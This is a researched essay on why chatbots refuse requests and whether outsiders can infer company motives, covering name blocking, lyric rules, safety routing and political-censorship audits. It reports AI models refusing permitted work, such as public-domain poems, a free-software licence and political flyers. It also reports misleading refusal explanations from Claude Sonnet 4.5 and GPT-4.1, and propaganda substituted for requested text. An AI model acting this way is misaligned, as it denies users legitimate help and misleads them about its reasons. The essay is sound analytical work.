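Journalists disagreed about how much was known. Benj Edwards, a reporter at Ars Technica, said that OpenAI had built a fixed list of blocked names in April 2023, after the dispute with Hood, to stop ChatGPT from inventing false claims about people. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* called this the same speculation others had offered, but concluded that blocking names was probably the cheapest way to avoid "nuisance legal threats".

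If Edwards was right, the block prevented a real harm, because ChatGPT could no longer accuse Hood of bribery. But it also stopped ChatGPT from telling users true things about him or anyone else with the same name. Turley objected that the company had first made false claims about academics and then "effectively erased" them. A company mainly concerned with lawsuits could stop once Hood's name no longer appeared, but concern for accuracy would have been a reason to improve the answers about him.

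The scope of the block also suggests that it was meant to protect OpenAI. Willison notes that it affected only the consumer apps, so software using OpenAI's programming interface could still produce all the names. A false accusation would hurt Hood wherever it appeared, but OpenAI may have expected outside developers to take the blame for what their software produced, as Hargadon's argument predicts. OpenAI could also have judged that most of the harm would come from ChatGPT's much larger audience.

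OpenAI had one legitimate reason for saying so little. People who ask a company to stop showing their personal information usually don't want the request announced. But OpenAI confirmed that it had a tool for hiding names and declined to say whose names were on the list, which left users to guess the rest. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* now explains publicly that people may ask the company to keep inaccurate, excessive or irrelevant information about them out of answers.

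The people who suspected a hidden list were right. Some thought the Rothschilds controlled it, but their only evidence was a shared name, and their theory couldn't explain why the same error protected an Australian mayor and a television presenter.

### Claude and copyrighted text

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic published new standing instructions that forbid Claude to copy out lyrics, poetry or extracts from prose works, however short. The ban covers even a single chorus, or lines that a user pastes in and describes as their own song. Once Claude has declined a request, it must also decline narrower versions of it for the rest of the conversation.

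Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the system prompt with the previous version and found that the passage on song lyrics was new. It appeared within days of the news that Sony and Warner Chappell were suing, and Willison doubted that the timing was a coincidence.

The timing suggests a link to the new lawsuit, but Anthropic had other reasons to act. The instructions came with a new model, Fable 5.1, so the company was rewriting them anyway. It had also faced legal trouble over lyrics for years. Hong counts five music-copyright suits against Anthropic, the first from October 2023, and Gizmodo reports that the company had already agreed with publishers to maintain safeguards against infringing outputs. The new lawsuit may have prompted the stricter wording, or Anthropic may have been trying to keep that earlier promise.

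The rule's wording is better evidence of its purpose than the date it was introduced. Anthropic's rule exempts lyrics and poems first published before 1929, such as a Keats ode. Reciting a poem from 1935 is no more dangerous than reciting one from 1928. The obvious difference is copyright, which in the United States generally lasts 95 years for works published in that period.

Anthropic gives a different explanation in *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?*, a help page about a separate filter that stops Claude's replies. It says these blocks don't reflect its judgement of whether content is appropriate, and that they generally exist because Claude's purpose is to create new content, "not to reproduce content that already exists". But that reason alone wouldn't explain why Anthropic lets Claude recite the Keats ode, which also already exists. The page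 also mentions that Anthropic's terms prohibit infringing other people's rights, which fits the exemption much better.

The copyright rule still protects people other than Anthropic. Songwriters and publishers earn money when websites license their lyrics, and they could lose some of it if people got the lyrics from a chatbot instead. Someone who believes AI companies should respect copyright might want the same rule even if nobody could sue. But the rule also bans quoting even a single line and helping with what a user says is their own song, which goes well beyond what is needed to protect a songwriter's income.

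The rule is also stricter than copyright law. By September 2026, American copyright had expired on works published in 1929 and 1930, but Anthropic's exemption doesn't cover them. The instructions also tell Claude to rely on its own information about a work's date, not the user's claims, and to decline if it is unsure. A user could therefore be certain that copying an old, obscure poem is legal and still have no way to get Claude to reproduce it.

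Complaints began almost immediately. The AI Downside's *'Responsible AI at Work'* (2026) collected several from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. One user had tried to convert a public-domain book of poetry to text and was blocked outright. Another commenter said that the error came from a copyright filter, and that Anthropic had probably not updated its list because the book's American copyright had expired only that January. This was a guess, but it fits Anthropic's admission on its help page that the filter sometimes stops people who aren't trying to copy anything.

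One user complained that Claude refused to transcribe a handwritten lyric sheet by an obscure punk band, yet helped extract the song's audio from YouTube and match the words to the vocals. The user summed this up as "Responsible AI at work". The two responses make little sense together if Anthropic's aim was to protect the band. They make more sense if its rule covers reproducing text but not the other task, as a rule written with lyric lawsuits in mind might.

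In *Tell HN*, a developer posting as freedomben suspected a more specific motive. Claude had repeatedly failed to add the AGPLv3, a free-software licence, to the developer's projects, and the attempts ended in the same filtering error. The developer wrote that this was "beginning to feel like an intentional decision". A motive is possible because the licence requires companies to share their code if they offer modified versions of a program over a network, and some companies avoid it for that reason.

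A filter against copying would probably catch a software licence such as the AGPLv3, even though the AGPLv3 permits anyone to copy it word for word. Developers need the exact wording, and the text appears in many projects online, so it closely resembles the material the filter is meant to stop. To test for hostility to free software, a developer could ask Claude for commercial licences of similar length and fame. If those requests failed as often, a filter that doesn't account for permission would be a better explanation than Anthropic's opinion of the AGPLv3.

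Copyright refusals can look like moral ones because the user often sees only that Claude has declined. The AI Downside quotes a user who accused Anthropic of "an unacceptable level of paternalism" after hearing in an interview that a model had refused to translate an article about immigration. If the story is accurate, the refusal could have come from a copyright filter, since a translation reproduces a whole article, or from a political rule. The account is second-hand and includes no error message, so readers can't tell which.

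### ChatGPT's switch to a more cautious model

OpenAI's safety routing affected people who were attached to one model, GPT-4o. In August 2025 the company made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. People began protesting on X within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model as an option within days.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied the protest through 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag, published between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read all of them and marked which of ten themes each contained. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13 percent described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6 percent did both. More than half contained none of the themes.

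Lai then used lists of phrases to test whether people who felt they had lost a choice protested differently. Among posts that mentioned such a loss, 27.7 percent also used the language of rights, consent or a say in decisions, compared with 14.9 percent of other posts. In the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", the share was 51.6 percent. Talk of grief and betrayal did not increase in the same way.

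These results fit Brehm's idea that people try to recover a lost freedom, but they don't show that losing the choice caused the demands for rights. Someone who writes that OpenAI "forced" a change is close to complaining about rights, so the two measures overlap in meaning even though Lai used separate word lists. The posts also came from only 381 accounts, which averaged almost four posts each, and people who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users.

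The study didn't measure what motives people inferred, but some posts reveal them. One user asked others not to hate GPT-5, because "It's not its fault that OpenAI is greedy". Another complained that users had "paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel". So some of GPT-4o's admirers already thought the company put money ahead of them by the time routing began.

In September, users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that some of its replies seemed to come from a different model. After they began complaining, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI had started testing a "safety routing system". When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying, or to a version of GPT-5 designed to take extra care.

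Turley added that the system judged each message separately, that the switch was temporary and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked. But users wouldn't think to ask unless they already suspected a switch. Those who had fought to get GPT-4o back in August now found that choosing it didn't guarantee an answer from it. To them the change could feel like losing the familiar model again, at the moments when they most wanted it.

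In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. About a week later, the company announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to reasoning models. More families sued that autumn. Users had good reason to suspect that OpenAI feared being held liable.

The same sequence of events is also consistent with a motive to reduce harm. The lawsuit described a terrible outcome, and a company that learned of it might want to prevent another one to protect users as well as itself. The harm and the liability are almost inseparable here, unlike with Claude's lyrics, where the date of a poem changes its legal status but not its effect on a reader. We therefore can't infer from the timing of routing which motive mattered more.

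Users of AI services often suspect that companies are trying to save money. In the complaints collected by The AI Downside, for example, one user of the search service Perplexity thought it was routing questions to "whatever the cheapest model was". The same theory about ChatGPT fits the August removal better than the September routing. A company can save the cost of running an old model by retiring it. But reasoning models usually generate a lot of extra text before they answer, so sending emotional messages to one would normally cost more per reply. Some messages went to GPT-5 instead, and OpenAI didn't publish how many or what they cost, so saving money could still have been the motive, but there is little evidence for it.

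Knowing how OpenAI chose the messages would be more informative. "Sensitive and emotional" could describe grief, a breakup or an affectionate conversation with a favourite model, as well as danger. If the system mainly caught people at risk and the second model helped them more, that would support OpenAI's account. If it caught every mention of sadness and replied with stock referrals, the company would look more interested in being able to say it had acted than in helping users. A user interviewed by Tang and colleagues had already described a refusal as "corporate", and an unexplained change of voice could easily give the same impression.

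In February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that only about 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. With so few users, saving money was a believable reason for retiring it. Avoiding liability was another, since several of the lawsuits concerned conversations with GPT-4o. People who had predicted in September that routing was a step towards removing the model were right that it would be removed, but that doesn't prove OpenAI had planned it.

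### Reading motives from uneven safeguards

Researchers infer corporate motives too. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) inferred them from how seven chat systems handled nine conspiracy theories in November 2024. Five theories were old, such as the claim that the American government was behind the September 11 attacks, and four were recent, such as the claim that Donald Trump had staged the attempt on his life. The researchers asked scripted questions in the manner of someone "casually curious" and classified the replies by whether, among other things, they corrected the theory, avoided the question or encouraged the user to look further.

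The systems differed widely. Perplexity corrected false claims most consistently and directed users to reliable sources. Grok's "Fun Mode" joked about the theories, treated them as open questions and recommended websites that promoted them. Google's Gemini often avoided answering, especially on politics, and gave one of three nearly identical stock replies to 36 questions.

These differences are a problem for the idea that liability determines strictness. Grok and Gemini were both public chatbots from American companies, so Hargadon's argument implies that they should have been similarly cautious. Yet Google blocked whole subjects, while xAI offered a mode that made fun of them. Legal exposure can't explain that difference, but reputation might. A careful image suited Google, which had suffered a scandal over its image generator nine months earlier, while xAI was selling a chatbot with an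 edgy personality. But if concern for reputation can explain both strictness and laxity, we can't use it to predict much unless we know beforehand what image each company wants.

The systems also treated some theories differently from others. All of them discussed the assassination of John F. Kennedy freely and often left open who was responsible. They expressed disapproval most often when asked about the "Great Replacement", a theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations, or about the false claim that Haitian immigrants were eating pets. FitzGerald and colleagues concluded that companies seemed especially keen not to appear racist. They acknowledged that the companies might sincerely want to reduce harm, but thought the motive was "perhaps more realistically" to protect their finances from a public backlash.

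That conclusion goes further than the audit can support, because a company concerned only with harm might produce much the same pattern. The gunmen who killed 51 people in Christchurch in 2019 and ten in Buffalo in 2022 both promoted the Great Replacement theory. Wondering whether the CIA killed Kennedy doesn't lead to comparable violence. FitzGerald and colleagues object that belief in one conspiracy theory makes people more open to others, but that danger is slower and less certain.

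The training data may also partly explain the pattern. FitzGerald and colleagues point out that historians and officials still disagree about parts of the Kennedy case, so a model trained on their writing would reflect some of that uncertainty. Fact-checkers had spent years on Barack Obama's birth certificate but only weeks on the 2024 election. A model could therefore answer the older question more firmly even if no one at the company had written a rule about it.

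The inference about racism depends most on the measure of disapproval, which is the least reliable in the study. Two researchers separately classified a sample of replies, and the study reports their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Most categories scored above 0.8, but disapproval scored 0.65, the lowest of the ten. On the more reliable measures, the racist theories got no special treatment. The systems regularly corrected them, but pointed to trustworthy sources less often than they did for several other theories.

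Gemini's stock replies are stronger evidence of a deliberate choice, since a model writing each answer afresh would be unlikely to repeat itself so closely. But they don't show whether Google wanted to keep voters from being misled or to avoid news coverage.

Users have good reason to infer that a restriction protects the company when it varies with the risk to the company while the danger to people stays the same. Claude's rule on poems meets this test because its cutoff follows copyright law, regardless of how a poem might affect its reader. OpenAI's block on certain names comes close, since the filter covered the company's own apps but not its API. Restrictions on conspiracy theories don't meet it, because the theories that would embarrass a company most are also among the most dangerous.

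A better audit would compare rumours that are equally harmless but embarrass different companies. Researchers could ask each chatbot about a debunked rumour of fraud at its own maker and a similar rumour about a rival, repeating the questions enough times to rule out chance. If Gemini avoided the rumour about Google but discussed the one about OpenAI, and ChatGPT did the reverse, harm reduction would be a poor explanation for either chatbot's behaviour.

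## Can an outsider tell a safety rule from political censorship?

When a chatbot declines to criticise a president, the rule behind the refusal could exist to protect the public or the president. Outsiders can rarely read the rule, so researchers send the chatbot many requests and look for patterns in what it declines.

An outsider's answer depends partly on what they mean by censorship. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, use the word for restrictions that a government requires and companies carry out. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, use it for refusals and omissions on political subjects, whether or not anyone intended them, because outsiders often can't assess intent. A researcher can find censorship in this second sense by counting refusals and omissions, but must also connect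 them to a government to find it in the first.

### How a paired-prompt test works

In a paired-prompt test, an auditor sends two requests that differ in one respect and compares the replies. One request might ask for a limerick mocking the leader of a governing party, and the other for one mocking the leader of the opposition. Both should otherwise use the same wording, language, model version, system prompt, randomness settings and account, and come from the same country. Each request should start a new conversation, because an earlier refusal can affect later replies. The auditor should send both at about the same time, since a company can adjust a filter overnight.

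Swapping one leader's name for another usually changes more than the politics. One leader may be more famous, or may have recently survived an assassination attempt, as Trump had when Meta AI stopped answering questions about the shooting. Auditors can reduce this problem by using many pairs, including some where they expect no difference.

They also need to repeat each request, because the same model can refuse a question once and answer it the next time. Dai and colleagues asked models to repeat Wikipedia articles, normally sending each article once per round. GPT-4.1 had not refused the article on anti-abortion movements in those rounds, but it refused 75 times when they sent the article 100 more times. It refused "History of abortion" all 100 times and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated article they used as a control.

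Smaller differences take more repeats to detect. If a chatbot refuses 10 percent of requests about one politician and 30 percent about another, an auditor would need about 60 replies on each to have a four in five chance of detecting the gap by the usual statistical standard. Five replies on each can reliably show only a very large difference. If three of those ten replies are refusals, all three would be about the same politician one time in six by chance alone.

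Repeating the same test many times is expensive. Dai and colleagues paid between $150 and $210 to run their 3,121 articles through GPT-5 once, so running them 100 times would cost at least $15,000. Repeating one question 100 times also reveals little about other questions on the same subject, so an auditor with a limited budget has to choose between more repeats and more topics.

Auditors should decide what counts as a refusal before they see the results. A chatbot asked for a flyer against a king might write one that praises him, or list arguments on both sides without taking the requested position. Ideally, two people classify each reply independently, without knowing which leader it concerns, and the auditor reports partial refusals like these separately so that readers can see whether they change the result.

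If a difference remains after all this, several explanations besides political bias may still fit. Some of them can be tested further.

| Rival explanation | A further test |
|---|---|
| One request is more dangerous than the other | Ask for something harmless about the same people, such as a biography |
| The model knows less about one subject | Ask simple factual questions and look for wrong answers |
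| The training text already avoided one subject | Ask in other languages, or test the model before its maker trained it to refuse |
| A filter reacts to a particular word | Replace the word with a synonym |
| The model's maker changed it during the test | Alternate the two requests and run the test again later |

### Do Chinese models refuse more?

Pan and Xu put the same 145 questions about Chinese politics to four models from China and five from the United States, released between 2023 and 2025. The topics came from Human Rights Watch reports, events that China had censored on social media, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. The researchers aimed to ask each model every question in 100 separate conversations but could not complete that many with Baidu's Ernie Bot.

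When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of them, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent. Pan and Xu counted only short replies containing phrases such as "I cannot" as refusals, so these figures leave out longer evasions.

Researchers looked for evasions by checking whether replies contained the key facts. By this measure, about 22 percent of DeepSeek's replies were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for OpenAI's models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. But two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, were about as accurate as OpenAI's. A model can also invent a biography because its training text contained little about the person.

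Pan and Xu then tested rival explanations. If the refusals came only from Chinese training text, the models should refuse far less in English. They refused somewhat less, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models.

Pan and Xu also looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that people in China could read about through Baidu, a censored search engine. Chinese models refused these much less often than the full set, so poor technology or general caution can't explain most of the difference. The comparison does less to rule out training data as the cause. Censored text could contain plenty about permitted subjects and little about dissidents, so a model trained on it could show a similar pattern. Pan and Xu accept that training data may account for part of the gap.

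ChatGLM refused least of the Chinese models, and it was the only one whose tested version came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. That fits the idea that the rules increased refusals, but it is a single model, and its academic origins could also explain why it refused less. Pan and Xu warn that their study is observational and does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

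Users can also miss a political restriction. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused. They suggest that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong may have been the cause. If so, most tourists who got this reply would probably mistake it for a malfunction.

### Who will a chatbot criticise?

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested whether laws against criticising rulers affect models used elsewhere. Meta set up the board to review its moderation decisions and funds it through an independent trust. In March 2026, researchers asked ten models from six companies, including Meta, for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities.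 The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

The researchers also asked for yes-or-no opinions of the same leaders and institutions, and for arguments or poems in favour of violence against them. They sent each request five times, in English from Australia, and collected 13,524 replies. They accessed the companies' models through programming interfaces with the optional safety filters off, so the consumer apps might give different results.

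On average, the models refused 34 percent of the requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive places and 14 percent of those about the freer ones. After adjusting for differences between models, places and targets, the researchers estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. The margin of error is very wide, from 2.8 to 27, partly because the study compared only ten places.

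The average also hides large differences between models. The table shows the models for which the Oversight Board gives both rates in its discussion.

| Model | Refused for freer places | Refused for restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
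| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

GPT-5.2 refused nearly a quarter of the requests, at almost the same rate for both groups. Someone who asked it only about the Saudi crown prince might have suspected deference to him, but a second request about a British or American leader would often have corrected that impression. The same comparison on Llama 4 Maverick would have strengthened the suspicion.

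Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against each of Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand and the Saudi crown prince. It sometimes explained that it could not make such material about any political leader, yet it produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. The explanation did not match what the model did, and a user who believed it would have thought the rule was neutral.

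These refusals could still have come from concern about safety. A protest flyer can get the person carrying it arrested in Riyadh, and Claude mentioned putting people at risk. The researchers sent their requests from Australia, but each flyer request began by stating that there was a protest in the country concerned, so a model could reasonably assume someone would carry the flyer there. The researchers did not also ask for flyers for a protest in Brisbane against the same ruler. That comparison would distinguish concern for the protester's safety from protection of the ruler.

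The opinion questions add some support for the safety explanation. The models refused 41 percent of them for both groups of countries. When they did answer, they were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries. Of the replies giving that advice, 57 percent mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12 percent of those advising against protest in freer countries. A model's written reasoning is not a reliable account of what produced its answer. But Llama 4 Maverick often advised against protesting a restrictive government and never recommended supporting one, which is hard to explain as sympathy for those governments.

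DeepSeek's answers fit that explanation less well. DeepSeek-V3 gave a favourable answer in all 60 of its usable replies to opinion questions about China. DeepSeek-R1 was favourable in 84 percent of its replies about China but only 2 percent of those about Turkey, although Turkey also punishes critics. Concern about protesters' safety should have affected the answers about both countries.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of requests for flyers and limericks about Taiwan, compared with 7.5 percent for the other freer places. No actively enforced Taiwanese law could explain the difference. Perhaps Taiwan's dispute with China made the subject look contentious, either in the training text or under some rule about sensitive conflicts.

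The Oversight Board lists training data, later training and deliberate restrictions as possible causes, but does not claim to know the cause. The Associated Press asked several AI companies to respond, but its story on the day of publication, carried by ABC News as *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), included no replies. The story also describes an earlier study by American academics, who found that government-influenced text in other languages can affect models built in the United States. When asked whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT said in English that China generally isn't considered one, and in Chinese that the answer depended on the definition. The academics found no evidence that governments had intentionally tried to influence chatbots' output.

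### Is the subject off limits, or only the request?

A model may refuse a political question because of its subject or because of what the person wants. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried to separate these causes. They wrote 3,600 provocative prompts, half based on censored tweets from five countries and half adapted from prompts about subjects that are sensitive in China. They then used GPT-4o to extract each prompt's topics and put them into a neutral question beginning "Can you answer questions about".

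A model that refused a prompt only because the request was harmful should accept the neutral version. The table covers five of the seven models and leaves out two that often gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to the neutral questions. One of those two, Llama 3.1 8B, did so 87 percent of the time.

| Model | Refused the original prompt | Refused the neutral question | Partly refused the neutral question |
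|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% | 19.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% | 16.5% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek R1, 70B version | 25.8% | 11.8% | 6.5% |

Every model gave fewer outright refusals on the neutral questions, so many of the earlier refusals were due to what the models were asked to do rather than the subject. The rate of outright refusal fell by 97 percent for Llama 3.3 and by 54 percent for DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek built this version of R1 by training a Llama model further, and that extra training may explain why R1 refused more of the neutral questions.

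That conclusion depends on whether the researchers count partial refusals. By outright refusals alone, DeepSeek was the most restrictive of the five models and Llama 3.3 the least. Adding partial refusals puts Llama 3.3 at 20.8 percent, above DeepSeek at 18.3 percent, and makes Mixtral the most restrictive at about 31 percent. Someone who saw only one version of the results could misjudge which company's model avoids politics more.

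A model may refuse a neutral question for reasons other than censorship, so Yadav and colleagues go too far in treating every outright refusal as censorship. Some of the tweets had been removed for breaking Twitter's own rules, and a neutral question about a violent topic can resemble a dangerous request, in which case refusing it would be ordinary over-refusal. A model could also decline because it had little information about an obscure topic.

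### Sudden changes and missing facts

Auditors who repeat the same test for months can see when a restriction appears. Dai and colleagues found that between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent. The Gaza war and ceasefire talks were in the news, and the researchers suggest that OpenAI may have been responding to outside pressure. But there were at most ten articles on the topic, so the change involved no more than four. OpenAI's newer GPT-5 showed no such increase, though a general company policy might have affected it too.

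GPT-4.1 was also the least consistent model in the audit. It sometimes refused and sometimes repeated 173 of the articles, while DeepSeek did this with only three articles in Chinese. The 100-run checks described above support a real increase in refusals about abortion, but Dai and colleagues did not report the same check for Israel.

In English and Chinese combined, DeepSeek refused about 31 percent of articles on subjects that China treats as sensitive, compared with 0.4 percent for GPT-5. It often returned the same error message, "Content Exists Risk", which suggests a separate filter. A fixed filter is better evidence of a deliberate rule than a refusal the model words differently each time, because someone has to install the filter and decide what it should block. But the filter doesn't show whether the company acted from conviction, fear of punishment or both.

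DeepSeek sometimes returned different text instead of an error. When asked to repeat an article about Taiwan, it described the island as an "inalienable part of China". Dai and colleagues did not include such replies in their refusal rates, so the rates understate how often the model withheld the requested text. The substituted text also reveals more than a refusal would. A company that wanted to avoid the dispute could have its model refuse, but this reply supported Beijing's position.

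A model's stated reason can make a political refusal look technical. GPT-4.1 mentioned length in 69.8 percent of its refusals. It cited length when it declined to repeat an article on the persecution of Uyghurs, but it repeated longer articles more than 380 times. Length might still have contributed, since the model was inconsistent, but a user who saw only this refusal could not have known how loosely the model applied its stated limit.

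Noels and colleagues looked for refusals and missing facts. They asked 14 models to "Tell me about" 2,371 political figures in up to six languages and analysed 156,486 replies. They divided refusals into errors, fixed messages repeated word for word, and refusals the model generated. Errors and fixed messages usually indicate a filter outside the model, while a generated refusal probably comes from the model's training.

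Only 3.3 percent of the replies were refusals, but they followed a pattern. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more often about people born in China than about others. With Google's default safety filters on, Gemini refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries.

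These models all tended to avoid politics in their developers' home countries, but probably not for the same reason. Chinese companies can face penalties for breaking content rules. Google faces no comparable American law about describing politicians, so Gemini's avoidance is more likely due to caution about elections, lawsuits or bad publicity. Counting refusals by nationality can't distinguish between these motives.

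To find omissions, Noels and colleagues looked for accusations and achievements that at least 80 percent of the models mentioned, then checked which models left them out. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but omitted more about them. This method could catch restrictions that a refusal count misses. But most of the models used to set the standard were Western, and they reached 80 percent agreement about criminal accusations for only 9 of 57 Chinese-born figures. Wenxiaoyan also wrote shorter replies overall, so it would omit more facts even without a political rule.

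### How government pressure reaches a chatbot

China's influence on chatbots is unusually well documented because much of it is written into law. The interim rules of August 2023 ban AI services from producing content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, among other things. Companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launching a service that could influence public opinion. China's internet regulator recorded 238 such filings in 2024.

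The regulator also checks what the models answer. Pan and Xu cite its statement that, during a 2025 enforcement campaign, the company 360 and others became more accurate at blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content". This statement is better evidence of intent than any refusal rate, because the regulator itself described the purpose. So a user who blames the Chinese government when DeepSeek won't discuss a dissident is making a well-founded guess, even though nobody has measured exactly how many of DeepSeek's refusals the rules cause.

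Laws against insulting rulers can affect a chatbot less directly. The researchers for the Oversight Board asked Gemini 3 Pro for a flyer against the king of Thailand from Australia, where Thai law did not apply. The model replied that it could not produce content that "violates lèse-majesté laws", which ban insulting a monarch. Google might have trained the model to respect such laws everywhere. The model could also have learned to link criticism of the king with these laws from text about people prosecuted under them, without any Thai official contacting Google.

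Social media companies sometimes comply with a national law by blocking a post only in that country, but a model that refuses everyone applies the restriction worldwide. The Australian user is refused whether or not Google intended this, but Google's intent matters to someone deciding whether to blame Google, Thailand or neither.

The American order of July 2025 against "woke AI" sets conditions for what federal agencies buy. Dai and colleagues summarise it as a policy of contracting only for language models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". The order does not forbid companies to sell other models to the public. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on how to apply these principles in agency contracts.

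A company could respond by making a separate version for the government or, to avoid maintaining two, by changing the model everyone uses. An audit of the public version could detect a change, but attributing it to the order would be difficult. OpenAI had already announced in February 2025, shortly after Trump returned to office, that it would give more weight to "intellectual freedom" in its moderation. If ChatGPT refused fewer political questions that autumn, the cause could have been the earlier policy, the order, a new model or customers' complaints.

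Officials can also apply pressure in private. In the summer of 2026, the Oversight Board sent freedom of information requests to governments in five countries, asking about attempts to influence chatbots' answers. All five declined, according to board member Asare-Kyei (2026) in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*. These refusals make it hard for an outsider to check a company's denial of government pressure, but they aren't evidence that the governments had pressured anyone, since governments can have ordinary legal reasons for declining such requests.

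### What the companies' own tests measure

In October 2025, OpenAI published a test of political bias that used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from liberal to conservative. Another AI model scored the replies for five problems, including one-sided coverage, personal political opinions and unjustified refusals. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias. People mostly ask ChatGPT about things other than politics, so the overall rate could be tiny even if a sizeable share of its answers to political questions were biased.

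Anthropic followed in November with a test that used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. In one pair, for example, one prompt asked for an argument for the Democratic approach to healthcare and the other asked for an argument for the Republican approach. A Claude model graded whether the two replies were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views and whether either refused the request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent for even-handedness and refused about 3 percent of the requests.

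In the study for the Oversight Board, the same model had one of the widest gaps, refusing 59 percent of requests for critical material about restrictive places and 16 percent about freer ones. This doesn't contradict its result on Anthropic's test, because that test covered American political disputes, where both sides can campaign freely, while the board's researchers also asked for flyers and limericks against foreign rulers. A good score on Anthropic's test is therefore poor evidence about whether Claude protects foreign rulers.

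The tests also use different standards for a good reply. The researchers for the Oversight Board required a yes or no to questions such as whether to support a government, and counted a balanced discussion without one as a refusal. OpenAI's test treats a model's personal political opinion as a form of bias, and Anthropic's gives credit for mentioning opposing views. A chatbot that set out both sides could therefore do well in the companies' tests but be counted as refusing in the board's.

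Both companies relied on AI graders, which can miss slant that human readers see and may share a blind spot with the model they grade. Companies also choose which topics to test and when to publish. Anthropic published its test materials, so outsiders can at least rerun the tests with different questions or human graders. But they can't see the companies' records, which could show what part of the system stopped each real request and whether the refusal rate differs by country.

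### Why a pattern rarely proves intent

A well-run audit can show that a model treats two sets of requests differently, and roughly by how much. It can also show that the model's explanation for a refusal is false. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made flyers about some political leaders, even though its replies stated that it would not make them about any, and an auditor can see this without knowing Anthropic's motives. Such evidence is often enough to justify a complaint, because users have reason to object to an uneven rule even if nobody designed it to be uneven.

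Motives are harder to establish because different ones can produce identical replies. In the invented example of politicians A and B, more refusals could make partisanship less likely but could not show whether the cause was a harm rule or corporate self-protection. Government pressure adds more possibilities. A company might refuse to criticise a foreign king because officials threatened it, because it feared they would, because it worried about protesters, or because its model learned from the cautious writing of people who live under that king. Any of these would produce the refusals Gemini gave about Thailand.

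A restriction may also have no single motive. One employee might add a topic to a filter for safety reasons, a lawyer might approve it because of a foreign law, and a manager might keep it because removing it could cause trouble. Researchers who study only the output would see one rule with one effect.

Direct evidence of a restriction's purpose usually comes from outside the audit. The wording of Grok's instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump showed its aim, and China's regulator published what it wanted companies to block. Internal messages, contracts or employee testimony could show the purpose of other restrictions. An audit can help investigators decide which documents to look for by identifying the model, the subject and the date the replies changed.

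Publishing an audit can also change what outsiders can infer from a model's later behaviour. Before July 2026, a company might not have known that its model helped people mock King Charles but not the king of Thailand. If a new version shows the same gap, ignorance is a less convincing explanation. The company could still have decided that flyers mocking the Thai king put protesters in danger, but it could then state that reason publicly, and outsiders could test it by asking for the same flyer for a protest in Brisbane.

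## What lowers unwarranted suspicion without hiding real choices?

A company can reduce suspicion by making its restrictions harder to notice, so a better measure of success is whether users suspect a motive more often when it is present than when it is absent. This is the share of users who suspect the motive when it caused their refusal, minus the share who suspect it when it didn't. Medical researchers use the same subtraction to judge diagnostic tests. A result of 1 would mean that users always judged correctly, and 0 would mean that their suspicions were unrelated to the company's real motives.

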